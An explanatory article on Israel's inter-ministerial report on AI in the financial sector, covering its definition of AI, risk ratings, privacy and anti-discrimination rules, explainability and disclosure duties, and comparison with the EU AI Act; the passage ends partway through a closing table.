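# Israel's interministerial report on artificial intelligence in the financial sector

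## What the report is and which systems it covers

In *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector", 2025), an Israeli inter-ministerial team recommended how banks, insurers and investment firms in Israel should use artificial intelligence (AI), and how their regulators should supervise them. Much of the report, which runs to more than 200 pages, deals with problems common to all financial firms, such as decisions that nobody can explain, discrimination and privacy. It then covers three areas in more detail: investment advice and portfolio management, bank credit, and insurance underwriting, which is an insurer's decision whether to cover someone and at what price. The team wrote for both the regulators and the firms they supervise, which it calls supervised institutions.

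### Who wrote it, and how

Six public bodies took part: the Ministries of Justice and Finance and four regulators. The Banking Supervision Department of the Bank of Israel, the country's central bank, supervises the banks. The Capital Market, Insurance and Savings Authority supervises insurers and the managers of long-term savings. The Israel Securities Authority supervises investment advisers, portfolio managers and mutual funds. The Competition Authority enforces competition law in finance and other sectors.

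Two lawyers led the work, according to the Bank of Israel's *פורסם הדוח הסופי של הצוות הבין-משרדי לבחינת שימושי בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי*, the joint press notice on the final report. Amir Wasserman is the legal adviser of the Securities Authority, and Sarit Felber heads the technological innovation and budget group in the Justice Ministry's economic law department. A steering committee oversaw their work, and its members included the heads of all three financial supervisors and of the Competition Authority. Officials who could turn the recommendations into directives therefore guided the drafting, which probably makes adoption more likely than if an outside commission had written the report.

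The project grew out of an academic study. In December 2020 the Justice Ministry invited researchers to map how financial firms were using AI and how regulators abroad were responding. A Tel Aviv University group, led by the law professors Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel with Dan Amiram and Ari Ahiaz of the management faculty, published the study in August 2022. The researchers advised against uniform rules for every use of AI merely because the uses share a technology. They wanted Israel to follow international standards and suggested that financial regulators begin with advice and credit.

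The team formed in December 2022 to continue this work. In April 2023 it asked for views and received responses from 17 industry bodies, civil society groups and academics. Over the following months it met banks, insurers, algorithmic traders, technology companies and foreign regulators.

In December 2023, while the report was being prepared, the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology and the Justice Ministry published the government's general policy on AI. Under that policy, each regulator handles AI in its own sector, instead of one law covering the whole economy. Rules should vary with risk and stay close to those of leading countries. They should also be "soft" for now, meaning principles, standards and voluntary codes that regulators can revise, in preference to statutes that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, would have to keep amending. The report applies this policy to the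 financial sector.

The interim report came out on 5 November 2024, the date on the Bank of Israel's copy of the joint notice, *הצוות הבין-משרדי לבחינת שימושי בינה מלאכותית במגזר הפיננסי פרסם דוח ביניים* (2024). The final report dates the interim version to October 2024. The notice invited comments until 15 December, and the team received 24 papers in response. Some commenters wanted regulators to set clear procedures and lists of risks, while others wanted firms to keep their freedom. The team mostly sided with the second group, but it changed its definition of AI and its risk scale in response to the comments. It published the final report in December 2025.

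### What force it has

The report's recommendations become binding only if a regulator writes them into a directive or the Knesset changes a law. In the chapter on internal governance, the team states that the measures there are not binding unless the financial regulators decide otherwise. Other chapters are easier to misread because the Hebrew often uses phrases such as "will be required", so someone who reads only a box of recommendations could mistake them for rules.

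Privacy law, the bans on discrimination and the banking supervisor's directives on risk management already apply to supervised institutions, whether a person, a formula or an AI model does the work. If a bank's model breaks one of these rules, the bank cannot cite the report's voluntary status as a defence.

For the next steps, the team prefers instruments that regulators can change quickly, such as administrative directives, temporary regulations, standards and self-regulation. It allows for legislation where an existing statute blocks a useful technology, or where regulators discover a risk they cannot deal with or a public interest they cannot protect under their current powers.

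The team wants to encourage AI in finance and adapt regulation where needed. Its reasons are that finance is already fairly tightly supervised, so regulators have the means to respond; that AI will spread through the sector sooner or later, so ignoring it is no solution; and that it could make services better and cheaper and increase competition.

The team's willingness to wait before setting hard rules also assumes that adoption is slow. The evidence for this is thin. In a 2024 survey by the Securities Authority, about half of mutual fund managers said they used AI, mostly to a limited extent in research and investment decisions. A 2022 survey of insurers and long-term savings firms found early use at several of them. Banks, however, had been using AI to underwrite loans for years. The team concedes that such surveys are rough because firms define AI differently. The surveys are also old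 for a technology that changes so quickly. The team remarks that other recent policy papers had lost relevance as language models advanced, and it calls its own report only a starting point.

### The principles that matter most

The team lists nine guiding principles. Several are general encouragements to innovate, experiment and stay flexible. Others would change the outcome of actual decisions.

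The team's main principle is that regulation should follow risk. Whether a new rule is needed, and how far it should go, should depend on the danger in the specific activity, the tools that already exist to control it, and what AI adds to it. The team also rejects the idea that using AI is in itself a reason for new rules. For example, if the law does not currently require a firm to give reasons for a certain kind of decision, switching to an AI model does not automatically create that duty. The regulator should first ask what the switch changes for the customer.

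Under the similar principle of technological neutrality, the existing framework for portfolio managers should stay, with additions only for what the technology changes. A client who hands savings to a portfolio manager runs the risk that they will be invested badly, whether a person or a model picks the shares. The team also wants different regulators to treat similar services with similar risks alike, because otherwise firms will arrange their business to fall under the most lenient authority.

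The principle of alignment with other countries has a commercial basis. Israel is a small market, so if it set its own technical requirements, foreign suppliers might decide not to adapt their products. Israeli firms that sell abroad would also have to satisfy two sets of rules.

Defining AI is in some tension with neutrality, which holds that the technology should not matter. The team makes an exception to neutrality where the technology creates a difficulty of its own, for example when nobody can trace how a system reached its output. A regulator who writes a rule for that difficulty has to say which systems it covers.

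### What counts as an AI system

Israeli law contains no binding definition of AI. The team proposes this one, in translation: a computer-based system, operating at varying degrees of autonomy, that aims to produce outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, and that may affect investors, customers or the activity of the supervised institution.

The team deliberately left a list of techniques out of the definition, with the European Union's experience in mind. The first draft of the EU's AI law included an annex of techniques, which legislators later deleted. Some commenters asked the team to limit the definition to systems that deal with customers, but it refused because a failure in an internal system can also seriously damage the institution.

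The definition is very broad, and its wording seems to cover even an ordinary spreadsheet. Suppose a loan officer types in an applicant's income, debts and requested sum, and a fixed formula forecasts whether the applicant will repay. The spreadsheet is computer-based and produces a forecast that may affect a customer. The definition also requires autonomy but sets no minimum, so the small amount in a formula that recalculates whenever someone changes a cell seems to be enough.

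The report's definition of AI is broad partly because it has no equivalent of the word "infers". The team took most of its wording from the EU's law and from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and both of those definitions describe a system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A formula that an analyst wrote out in full does not infer anything in the usual sense, so a European bank has some grounds for treating its spreadsheets as outside the EU definition. The team does not explain why it dropped the word.

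After commenters complained that the definition would cover trivial software, the team gave institutions some discretion. Subject to the regulator's guidelines, an institution may decide that a computer-based system is not in essence an AI system, even if it formally meets the definition. The spreadsheet with the fixed formula looks like a clear case for this. A credit scorecard is harder to classify. Its formula may be just as short, but a statistical program chose the weights by fitting them to thousands of past loans. The team offers no test for whether a system is in essence AI. Until a regulator does, an institution that excludes such a scorecard would do well to write down why.

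Regulators can also narrow the scope from their side. The team presents its definition as a base to which they may attach further definitions, according to the purpose of a given rule:

- A materiality condition would limit a rule to systems with a material effect on investors, customers or the institution.
- A definition of machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, would suit rules on explanation and risk management, where learned systems raise the sharpest questions.
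- A definition of generative or general-purpose AI would suit rules about the enormous datasets behind such systems and the variety of things that people can do with them.

This modular design adds complexity because it has several layers of definition, as the team acknowledges when discussing definitions abroad. An institution's system might count as "AI" under a disclosure rule but fall outside a governance rule.

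### How risky is the system?

If a system meets the definition, the institution has to judge its risk. The team offers an example scale with two levels, low-medium and high. The interim report had three levels, and the team merged the lower two to make the scale easier to apply.

In rating a system, the institution considers the risk to customers, investors or the public, and separately the risk to itself. A system that helps decide on credit can harm customers by cutting off their access to loans or making loans more expensive. A system that checks for money laundering may do customers no direct harm, but if it fails, the bank may face sanctions and lose its reputation. A system that plays only a marginal part in a decision poses less risk than one that makes the decision. Regulation of the system's developer, including foreign regulation, may also affect the rating.

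The team's examples of low-medium risk are routine back-office data handling, spam detection, and chatbots that perform simple tasks. Its high-risk examples are a system that analyses a client's attitude to risk and builds a managed portfolio to match, one that prices life insurance using personal information, and a fraud detector whose output may shut a customer out of banking services. The team stresses that these are only illustrations and that each system needs its own examination. Systems rated high-risk face stricter expectations about explanation, human control, discrimination checks and governance.

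Each institution first classifies its own systems by risk. A regulator may later decide that certain systems are always high-risk, or require an institution to change a rating and its safeguards. One commenter argued that institutions are best placed to judge, while others wanted firmer direction. Some commenters asked for measurable criteria, such as the size of the possible effect on a person or the amount and nature of the personal data involved. The team declined to set any, reasoning that adoption is at an early stage, systems vary widely and financial regulation already contains frameworks for managing risk.

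That is reasonable, but it gives firms an incentive to rate their own products low, because a high rating costs them money. Without common criteria, two banks could rate the same product differently and each could defend its choice. The main check is the regulator's power to overrule a rating, which will work only if regulators look at the ratings.

Three common systems show how the scale applies in practice.

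The team did not rate an internal tool that summarises documents, but its criteria can be applied to one. The tool meets the definition because it produces content and may affect the institution's activity. If staff use it on market reports or internal procedures, it resembles routine data handling and belongs at low-medium. That changes if they use it to summarise loan applicants' files, because a summary that omits a source of income could lead the institution to refuse someone a loan. The rating should then depend largely on whether the loan officer still reads the file.

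The team gives a customer-service chatbot that provides general information about the institution as an example of a low-medium rating. In the 2024 notice, the Bank of Israel used a basic chatbot as its example of a system that should face lighter demands than credit underwriting. But if the same chatbot began to recommend investments based on a customer's finances, the team's reasoning would point to a high rating, although the team does not discuss that case.

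We can also safely infer that an automatic loan decision is high-risk. The team's table of examples contains no loan decision, but the team uses credit to explain what risk to customers means, and no person reviews the model's decision before a loan is refused.

### The European Union's different route

The EU has adopted a binding law that applies across all sectors, an approach Israel's government decided against. The EU AI Act sorts systems into four categories. It prohibits practices whose risk it treats as unacceptable, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. High-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, are lawful if they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight. The Act also requires that people be informed about chatbots and deepfakes, and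 a system subject to this requirement can also be high-risk. Systems in the lowest category, such as spam filters and video games, carry no obligations. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The team considered these categories but did not copy them. It saw no need for a level of unacceptable risk, since that category consists of practices the European legislature has banned. In its view, the risks that call for transparency and those of general-purpose models can be mild or severe, so they are not a separate level.

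The larger difference is that the EU legislature has itself named the high-risk uses, whereas the Israeli proposal leaves each institution to rate the systems it uses. The EU also places most of the duties on the companies that develop the systems, while the Israeli proposal keeps the institution that uses a system answerable for it. The two approaches can also rate the same system differently. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, exempts the detection of financial fraud from its entry on creditworthiness, but the Israeli team gives a fraud detector that can lock customers out as an example of high risk. The Israeli team also considers danger to the institution itself, which the European list does not.

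An Israeli lender or insurer with customers in the EU may have to work with both the Israeli and EU schemes. The EU AI Act's duties on credit scoring and insurance pricing were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Such a firm should therefore confirm the date in force before making plans.

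## Using personal data and preventing discrimination

A bank building a loan model usually starts with its own customers' records of income, debt and repayment. Israeli law classes salary and financial activity as especially sensitive information, which brings stricter security and reporting duties. The Privacy Protection Law of 1981 covers these records whatever the technology, but Israel's interministerial team on AI in the financial sector concedes that some of the law's basic rules are poorly suited to training models.

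### Why consent and purpose fit training badly

The law forbids anyone to infringe a person's privacy unless that person consents or legislation authorises it. Consent must be informed, so the customer has to know what the firm will do with the data and who else will receive them. In practice, private firms rely on consent or on defences in section 18 of the law. Under the purpose limitation rule, a firm may use personal data only for the purpose for which it obtained them.

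Israeli courts take purpose limitation seriously. In one case the report describes, the insurer IDI received an attachment order requiring it to freeze any assets it held for a debtor. IDI kept the information after the proceedings ended and later refused to sell the debtor a policy because of it. The district court held that insurers may not use such orders to classify customers. The Supreme Court agreed in 2014 and added that IDI must remove the information from its institutional memory for every purpose except the original one. Developers training an underwriting model would probably want to use such records.

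When a bank asks for a customer's data to run a finished credit model, it can explain which data the model uses and what decision it produces. During development it often can't, because nobody knows yet which correlations the model will find, or sometimes even what product will result. The bank can then either describe its purpose in general terms, in which case the customer's consent is hardly informed, or name a narrow purpose and limit what it can later do with the data. Developers also want as much data as possible because they cannot tell in advance what will be useful, but the principle of data minimisation requires them to collect only what they need.

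Relying on customers' consent was already a problem before AI. The report refers to Professor Michael Birnhack, who cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of various websites would take an average of 201 hours a year. Customers also have little power to refuse. In 2004, Israel's Standard Contracts Tribunal ruled against a Bank Leumi term that required customers opening an account to broadly waive bank secrecy towards the bank's affiliated companies.

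The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is stricter than Israeli law in that it requires a legal basis for all processing of personal data, whereas Israeli law requires consent only where the processing infringes privacy. But the GDPR is also more flexible, because it recognises several legal bases besides consent, such as a firm's legitimate interests. Some commenters on the interim report feared that Israel would adopt the GDPR's restrictions without this flexibility.

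### New legal bases, and data the firm already holds

The team therefore proposes legislation that would add legal bases for developing and training AI systems, together with protections for the people whose data firms use. It leaves open whether Israel should copy the European bases or write one specifically for AI, since Europeans still disagree about how theirs apply to training. When the team finished its report, the Justice Ministry was planning a broader amendment that would bring Israeli privacy law closer to the GDPR.

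In the meantime, the team wants firms to ask for consent more clearly where a use is high-risk, hard to understand or outside what a customer would reasonably expect. A firm might ask the customer to opt in, or list possible uses and let the customer choose which to accept. It could make a service conditional on consent to training, provided the trained system is used for that service. For basic financial services, the condition would be acceptable only if the firm needs it to serve that particular customer, so a bank could not refuse someone a basic account merely for withholding consent to training.

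The team also suggests that regulators consider a wider right to withdraw consent. The firm would remove the customer's data from the training set from that day on but would not have to retrain the model. This would spare firms a large expense, but the model would retain whatever it had already learned from the data.

Banks and insurers also hold decades of records from people who never heard of AI training. The team judges these case by case, according to the consent that the customer gave and what the firm now plans to do:

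- If customers gave their data for credit underwriting and the bank now uses AI for that same underwriting, it does not need new consent merely because the technology has changed.
- If the bank wants to train a general-purpose model, or to build a different service from the one the customer sought, it needs separate consent.
- If the purpose is the same but the method would surprise customers, it also needs separate consent. The team's example is a bank that uses the photographs on customers' identity cards to train a face-recognition system against fraud.

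A bank still has to find the old consent and compare it with the new plan, so this is not a general waiver of renewed consent. The difficult cases will probably depend on how broadly the bank worded its original purpose. The team accepts that improving a service can include training the systems that deliver it, but it rules out selling the data to another company for that company's own AI.

### Anonymous data and who gets access to them

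A firm that cannot reach its former customers may be able to anonymise their records instead, since privacy law does not cover data that nobody can link to a person with reasonable effort. But the data remain personal if a bank replaces each name with a code and keeps the key. Even without a key, someone may identify a customer by matching a pattern of purchases against other information, and AI makes this easier.

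The interministerial team treats anonymisation as a way to reduce risk. It suggests that regulators guide firms to assess the risk of re-identification before using the data and throughout the system's life, taking into account other publicly available datasets. Firms should secure anonymised data too, and any outside recipient should promise by contract not to re-identify anyone. Where a low risk remains after good anonymisation, regulators could consider allowing firms to let customers opt out instead of asking each one to opt in. Some commenters worried about the cost and doubted that financial firms could judge anonymisation methods themselves. The team kept the recommendations but pointed regulators to the Privacy Protection Authority for advice on accepted techniques.

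Anonymous data also matter for competition. Five banking groups hold about 98% of Israeli banking assets, and established firms have years of customer records on which to train models. A newcomer can rent computing power and hire engineers, but it cannot easily obtain a comparable loan history. The team recommends access to aggregated, anonymous data so that competition can develop, but the Bank of Israel recorded a reservation about this recommendation.

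The privacy chapter describes a practical difficulty with sharing data. Totals for large groups of borrowers are fairly safe to share, but a lender can't learn much from them about which individual will repay. More detailed records would be more useful for training models but easier to trace back to people. The team also considers it too early for concrete steps on matters such as data-sharing rules because firms are adopting AI slowly, so newcomers are unlikely to get much data soon.

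### Taking data from the web

A lender that lacks data might want to collect it from social networks. The Privacy Protection Authority said in draft guidance, published for comment in 2025, that scraping personal data from the internet for an AI system, including to train one, is a forbidden infringement of privacy unless the person gave informed consent. The guidance was still a draft when the team described it.

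The team proposes, more tentatively, that the financial regulators and the Justice Ministry examine whether rules could set out when scraping is lawful. It doubts that people who post a photograph publicly expect a financial firm to train a model on it or use it in a decision about them. Possible safeguards, taken from the EU's data protection board, include leaving out sensitive categories of data, not scraping websites that block it, and keeping a list of people who object. Until rules exist, a lender would be unwise to assume it can use public profiles without restriction.

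### What a system infers about a person

A model can also infer personal data that nobody supplied. For instance, researchers have predicted personality traits from financial transactions. A customer who agreed to share a list of purchases may not know that it can reveal such traits.

The team considers inferences about a person to be personal data under existing law, even when they are wrong. If a customer agrees to a credit rating, the rating is therefore protected, and the lender needs a further legal ground before using it to develop another service.

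For high-risk decisions, the team also proposes requiring that inferences be reasonable, an idea from a 2019 article by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. The requirement has three parts. The input data must be acceptable, which excludes protected characteristics such as sexual orientation. The inference must be relevant to the decision, so a loan system must not infer an applicant's ethnic origin. Finally, the data and the model must be statistically reliable.

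Suppose a lender's model treats late-night spending as a sign of depression and marks the applicant down. The lender would have to justify using health in this way, show that it is relevant to repayment, and show that late-night spending indicates depression. It would probably fail on the last requirement, even if it met the other two.

One commenter objected that special rules on inference belong in primary legislation and should not apply only to finance. The objection has some force, because the team admits that its rule does not follow entirely from privacy law. The team justifies the rule by the special relationship between financial firms and their customers, and lets regulators decide how much detail to add.

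### How a system comes to discriminate

Keeping protected characteristics out of the input does not guarantee equal treatment. The team describes several ways in which a system can go wrong.

If a bank's loan records include few people from a minority, a model trained on those records may misjudge members of that group. Even plentiful data may reflect past prejudice. If loan officers once refused a group unfairly, a model trained on their decisions will tend to refuse it too. Its refusals then enter the next round of training data and strengthen the pattern.

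Proxy variables are harder to spot. These are neutral-looking items, such as a browsing history or the name of a university, that correlate with a protected characteristic. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, described student loan applicants with otherwise identical details who faced different fees and interest depending on where they had studied, which correlated with race. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that systems used to select American patients for special care programmes picked too few Black patients because they relied on past medical spending.

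Automation can also reduce prejudice. A model's decisions don't depend on mood, and it may predict repayment more accurately than a loan officer, so people whom banks used to turn away could get credit. But a biased model can affect everyone who applies, which is more people than a single biased loan officer could reach.

### What Israeli law forbids

The main statute is the law of 2000 against discrimination in products and services, which expressly covers banking, credit and insurance. It forbids providers to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, nationality, country of origin, sex, sexual orientation, age, personal status, parenthood and place of residence. Because place of residence is on the list, a postcode in Israel is close to being a forbidden ground in its own right, and not only a proxy for one. The team nevertheless lists the postcode among its examples of data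 that are not discriminatory in themselves.

The law allows firms to treat customers differently when the nature of the product or service requires it. Courts decide case by case when this exception applies, and the team deliberately takes no position on its scope. AI makes the exception harder to use, because a firm that cannot explain why its model treated customers differently may struggle to show why the service required it.

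The same opacity makes enforcement harder. The statute lists forbidden grounds, but a customer, a bank or a regulator may be unable to tell which data led to a decision. American regulators have dealt with this partly by looking at results. The Federal Trade Commission examines a model's inputs and outcomes. If a neutral-looking model harms a protected group, the commission asks whether the firm can justify the model and whether a less discriminatory one would have served the same purpose. Israeli courts have also recognised discrimination by result in various contexts.

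### Testing the results

The team recommends checks throughout a system's life. The data used to train, validate and test it should be representative and varied, and firms should keep examining the system after they introduce it. To supplement these checks, firms should test the system's outcomes to make sure that it does not in practice treat groups with similar data differently.

In this example with invented numbers, a bank compares 1,000 loan applicants from group A with 1,000 from group B who have similar incomes, debts and requested loans. Its model approves 700 from group A and 560 from group B. To check whether place of study is acting as a proxy for group membership, the bank retrains the model without it and runs the same applications again.

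| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 14 percentage points |
| Without place of study | 690 of 1,000 (69%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 2 percentage points |

The original gap is large. Group B's approval rate is 80% of group A's, and the model rejects 440 people from group B compared with 300 from group A. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because random variation would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points if both groups had the same likelihood of approval.

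The bank should explain the 14-point gap, but the gap still does not prove unlawful discrimination. The groups' finances were similar only on the items the bank compared, and they might differ on something it left out, such as missed payments. After customers complained in 2019 that women got lower limits on Apple's credit card, New York's financial regulator investigated and found no discrimination by sex.

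The second row of the table shows that removing the place of study closes most of the gap, so it is probably acting as a proxy for group membership. The bank should next check whether it helps predict repayment among applicants who are otherwise alike. If it adds little, the bank can drop it. If it does improve predictions, the bank would need to ask whether another measure, such as the applicant's own repayment record, could predict repayment as well with less harm.

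The team's summary of its recommendations gives no figure at which a gap becomes unacceptable. A fixed number would be easy to apply, but firms might treat anything just below it as safe. Without one, a bank would do well to write down in advance the size of gap that will trigger an investigation, because it is easy to excuse a gap after seeing it.

Testing a loan system for discrimination conflicts with the privacy rules. The bank must know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to, but a loan system is not supposed to work out anyone's ethnic origin. The EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. An Israeli bank that does something similar should at least keep those data away from the model and from the staff who decide on loans.

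### Bank credit

The Credit Data Law of 2016 set up a national database of people's credit histories at the Bank of Israel. Under section 51, a credit bureau that builds a statistical model to rate customers may not consider their sex, age, sexual orientation, race, religion, country of origin, nationality, place of residence, or family or health status.

The section binds credit bureaus, while a bank that builds its own model falls under the general law against discrimination, which allows distinctions that the service requires. For example, a bureau must leave age out of its rating, but a bank might argue that it needs a borrower's age to assess a long loan. The bank would have to make that case itself. If it buys a rating from a bureau, any other variables it adds are still subject to the general law.

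The statute's drafters also reasoned that sharing more personal data can reduce discrimination. In their view, lenders who know little about an individual fall back on group characteristics such as sex or religion, and those matter less once a lender can see how the person has repaid. This works only if the added data concern the applicant's own conduct, since browsing history or place of study could act as proxies for the group characteristics.

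Banks have additional duties. They may not unreasonably refuse certain services, such as opening a current account on certain terms, which matters when a bank's fraud detection system blocks customers. Judges have also said more than once that banks are partly public in character and therefore owe their customers equality and fairness.

Israeli banks have a good opportunity to build in these checks early. The Bank of Israel's press notice *שימוש ב-AI* (2026) describes 2024 and 2025 as years of first experiments and initial use of AI in the country's banks, and lists credit and underwriting among the main uses worldwide. Statistical credit models are much older and can contain the same proxies, so banks should test the models they already have now rather than wait for newer systems.

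### Insurance underwriting

Insurers charge customers different premiums according to their risk. A life insurer that ignored age would charge a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old the same premium, giving younger customers good reason to leave. Israeli law allows insurers to price by risk where the nature of the insurance requires them to distinguish between customers, but a characteristic is not automatically lawful to use just because it correlates with claims. In *Tamir v Bank Hapoalim* (2022), Supreme Court justices commented on the use of age in setting premiums and on the hypothetical case of life insurance priced by origin.

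The rules are most precise for disability. An insurer may treat a disabled person differently if it relies on actuarial, statistical, medical or other information that is reliable and relevant to the particular risk, and if the treatment is reasonable in the circumstances. It must also give the person written reasons, including a summary of the information it relied on. An insurer that uses an opaque model to set terms could struggle to meet these requirements, because a good overall record of predicting claims doesn't show that the model had relevant data about a particular person's disability.

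AI lets insurers divide customers into smaller groups, which can make premiums more accurate but can also hide the use of proxies for protected traits such as ethnicity. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that people in minority neighbourhoods in several American states paid more for car insurance than people elsewhere. To test for discrimination, an insurer should compare customers with similar expected claims, since unequal premiums alone may reflect unequal risk. If two groups of drivers both average 2,000 shekels per driver in annual claims, but one group pays 2,400 shekels each and the other pays 2,900 for the same cover, risk does not explain the 500-shekel difference.

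## Explaining decisions, involving people and informing customers

A customer who has just been refused a loan wants to know why, and may want someone at the bank to review the application. Outcome tests are little help with this, because they show how a system treats groups of customers. Israel's interministerial report on artificial intelligence in the financial sector addresses these wishes in chapters on explanation, human involvement and disclosure. The chapters are linked, because an institution that does more in one of these areas may be able to do less in another.

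### Who needs an explanation

The team distinguishes general explainability, the ability to explain a system's features and how it works overall, from specific explainability, the ability to explain how it reached a particular decision. A bank may know that its credit model uses income, debts and repayment history but still be unable to say why it turned down one applicant.

The institution mostly needs general explainability. Even if a system only assists staff, the institution has to choose one that suits its purpose, use it within its limits and notice when it stops working properly. A regulator usually needs the same kind of information to check that the institution is obeying the law. If the public also had this information, academics and civil society groups could look for bias.

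Customers generally need a specific explanation. Without one, they have no basis for an appeal and can't learn anything from the decision. In the report's example, a customer who finds out that late electricity payments raised the price of a loan can start paying on time.

### Why there is no duty to explain every decision

The team thinks that the size and complexity that make some advanced systems black boxes may also make them more accurate. If regulators demanded a specific explanation for every decision, institutions could not use these systems and might use less accurate ones instead. Detailed explanations could also expose trade secrets.

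The accuracy argument for opaque models depends on how much accuracy they add, and the report gives no figures for this. A bank that wants to rely on the argument should compare its opaque model with a simpler one on the same past loans. If the two predict repayment about equally well, the bank has little reason to choose the one it can't explain.

American law is stricter on credit. Lenders there must give reasons for certain decisions that harm the customer, and in 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told them that this applies to algorithms too, and that the reasons must fit the individual case. The Israeli team prefers to decide case by case, using these tests:

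- **Existing law.** Any existing duty to give reasons still applies when an institution uses AI. Where there is none, the other tests help regulators decide whether to add one.
- **Importance.** Regulators should consider explanation duties for high-risk systems and for decisions that matter to the customer or the institution.
- **Harm to the customer.** A refusal calls for an explanation more than an approval does, because customers rarely appeal against getting what they asked for.
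- **The AI's share in the decision.** A system that merely organises information in the background needs no explanation. The demands are also lighter if a person makes the decision and can give reasons for it, but not if that person merely passes on the system's answer.
- **Compensating alternatives.** Another safeguard may take the place of a specific explanation, sometimes even for a high-risk system.

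When an institution cannot explain an AI system's decisions, alternatives that can compensate include human involvement, close control of the system's results, and the option of a human service. The human service must be as good as the automated one and available on similar terms, because otherwise the institution would be steering customers towards a system whose decisions it cannot explain.

These alternatives do not all help the same people. Close control of results can assure a bank and its regulator that a model performs well overall, but a refused applicant still does not learn why. The team says an alternative must adequately serve the purposes of an explanation, so a regulator could reasonably reject one that does nothing for the customer. An alternative also cannot override a statute, so an insurer required to give a disabled customer written reasons still must do so, however carefully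 it monitors its model. The team suggests reviewing such duties where they obstruct AI.

The final version also accepts that a partial explanation is sometimes enough. A system might show how much weight it gave to each item without showing why. That can reveal a mistake, such as counting a debt the applicant had already repaid. The team added this option partly because large models had begun to produce some form of explanation or list their main sources. A plausible explanation may still be wrong, so a bank should test it, for instance by changing the item that supposedly decided the case and running the application again.

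The team's shorter accounts of its position differ. Its joint press notice says institutions would have to explain how a system works but not necessarily each decision. Someone who read only that notice might wrongly conclude that a bank never needs to explain an individual refusal. The executive summary says regulators should consider both kinds of explainability for high-risk systems. The full chapter reconciles the two accounts by saying that an institution should have a general understanding of any AI system it operates. For high-risk systems, regulators should also consider requiring general and specific explanations for themselves and for customers, subject to the tests above. The team favours encouraging disclosure to the wider public because it doubts that regulators can compel it.

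### When a person should take part

A person may catch a system's errors or understand circumstances that a model cannot account for. People may also feel they have lost control of their lives if a machine alone makes decisions about them. In licensed professions such as investment advice, there is also a legal argument for human involvement, because licensing is meant to ensure that a competent person looks after the client's interests.

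Critics doubt that human involvement improves results. People tend to follow a system's recommendation, so they may miss its errors, and they have biases of their own. An institution could also get round a rule against fully automatic decisions by employing someone to approve whatever the system produces. Critics also object that human involvement makes it less clear who is responsible. An employee who isn't sure whether the system has failed might overrule it to avoid blame, or might leave a bad decision in place for fear of being responsible for changing it.

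The team considers human involvement a potentially effective safeguard but rejects requiring it for every decision, which could add costs, discourage institutions from adopting AI and reduce the benefits for customers. It wants a person involved in real time only if the decision is high-risk and important to the customer, the technology plays a significant part, and no compensating alternative exists. For other decisions, a person can get involved afterwards, if the customer appeals. This is cheaper, but it depends on customers knowing they can appeal and being able to.

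The team holds that the institution remains accountable. The team rejected a commenter's claim that human involvement depends on the contract with the developer, because the institution chooses the system and must pick one that people can control. This tells customers whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't remove an employee's fear of blame. A bank would have to address that fear itself, for example by not punishing staff for reasonable decisions to overrule the model.

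Explanation and human involvement can partly replace each other. If a system can explain its decisions, the team thinks real-time human involvement is probably unnecessary and an appeal or human control may be enough. Human involvement can also compensate for a missing explanation, but an appeal does this poorly, because the customer doesn't know what to dispute and the reviewer can't tell what the model got wrong. The appeal is much more useful if the reviewer assesses the whole application afresh.

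Whether or not a person is involved in individual decisions, the team wants people to help monitor the system as a whole, especially when it is new. Some of this monitoring can be automatic. Where a person already makes each decision, human oversight can focus on the system's overall performance. The team clarified this after comments on the interim version and added that monitoring does not always remove the need for a person in individual decisions.

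Some commenters wanted every institution to offer a human alternative, so that a lender using AI would also have to keep a human credit department. The team refused to make this a general duty. Whether an institution had to offer a human alternative would depend on how essential the service is, whether some people would struggle with the automated version, and whether they could go elsewhere. A portfolio manager might advertise that only AI picks its investments, and clients who dislike this can choose another firm. A basic bank account would be a harder case. Where a human option exists, the institution should tell customers about it, and those who choose the automated service should still be able to appeal to a person.

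### Telling customers that AI is in use

The team recommends that institutions tell customers when they use AI, particularly while the technology is new and customers can still choose a service without it. Notice matters most when AI materially affects the service or when a customer might mistake a chatbot for a person. It is unnecessary when the use of AI is obvious. The wording should be neutral, because a notice that sounds like a warning could drive people away from a good service.

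Some commenters wanted to limit notice to customers who deal with the system directly. The team disagreed, since a portfolio manager's model can affect the savings of clients who never see it.

Customers learn little from being told only that an institution uses AI. If the system has material effects, the team also wants institutions to disclose what the technology changes, before the customer buys the product or signs up for the service. In an example added to the final version, a system analyses shares using only companies' financial statements. It will miss a serious setback that a company announces after publishing its accounts, so customers should know about this limit. The team left the detailed rules to each regulator because financial services already have many disclosure duties.

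Disclosure also matters when banks use AI to market loans. A system might detect that a customer has bought a plane ticket and immediately offer a loan for the trip. A directive on consumer credit, in force since March 2024, already forbids aggressive marketing and requires banks to find out what customers need before offering credit. Banks must also disclose the purpose of a marketing call and the details of the loan. Under the team's general test, the bank should also say that AI selected the offer if the system played a material part in it. Mentioning the plane ticket would be even more useful, because it would show the customer what prompted the offer.

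Some firms boast about AI that they barely use or don't use, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers over such claims. The Israeli team sees no need for a special rule, because financial law already forbids misleading statements and regulators can rely on guidance, enforcement and public education. Commenters asked for more specific measures, but the team declined to add them.

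### One loan application, four ways

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a 50,000-shekel loan. Such a credit decision is high-risk, but the team would expect different things from the bank depending on how it uses its AI model.

| How the bank decides | Specific explanation | Human involvement | Notice of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Yes, unless an alternative compensates | Before the refusal, unless an alternative compensates | Yes |
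| The model refuses, and a person reviews on request | At least a partial one, in most cases | On appeal, if another safeguard supports it | Yes, and of the right to review |
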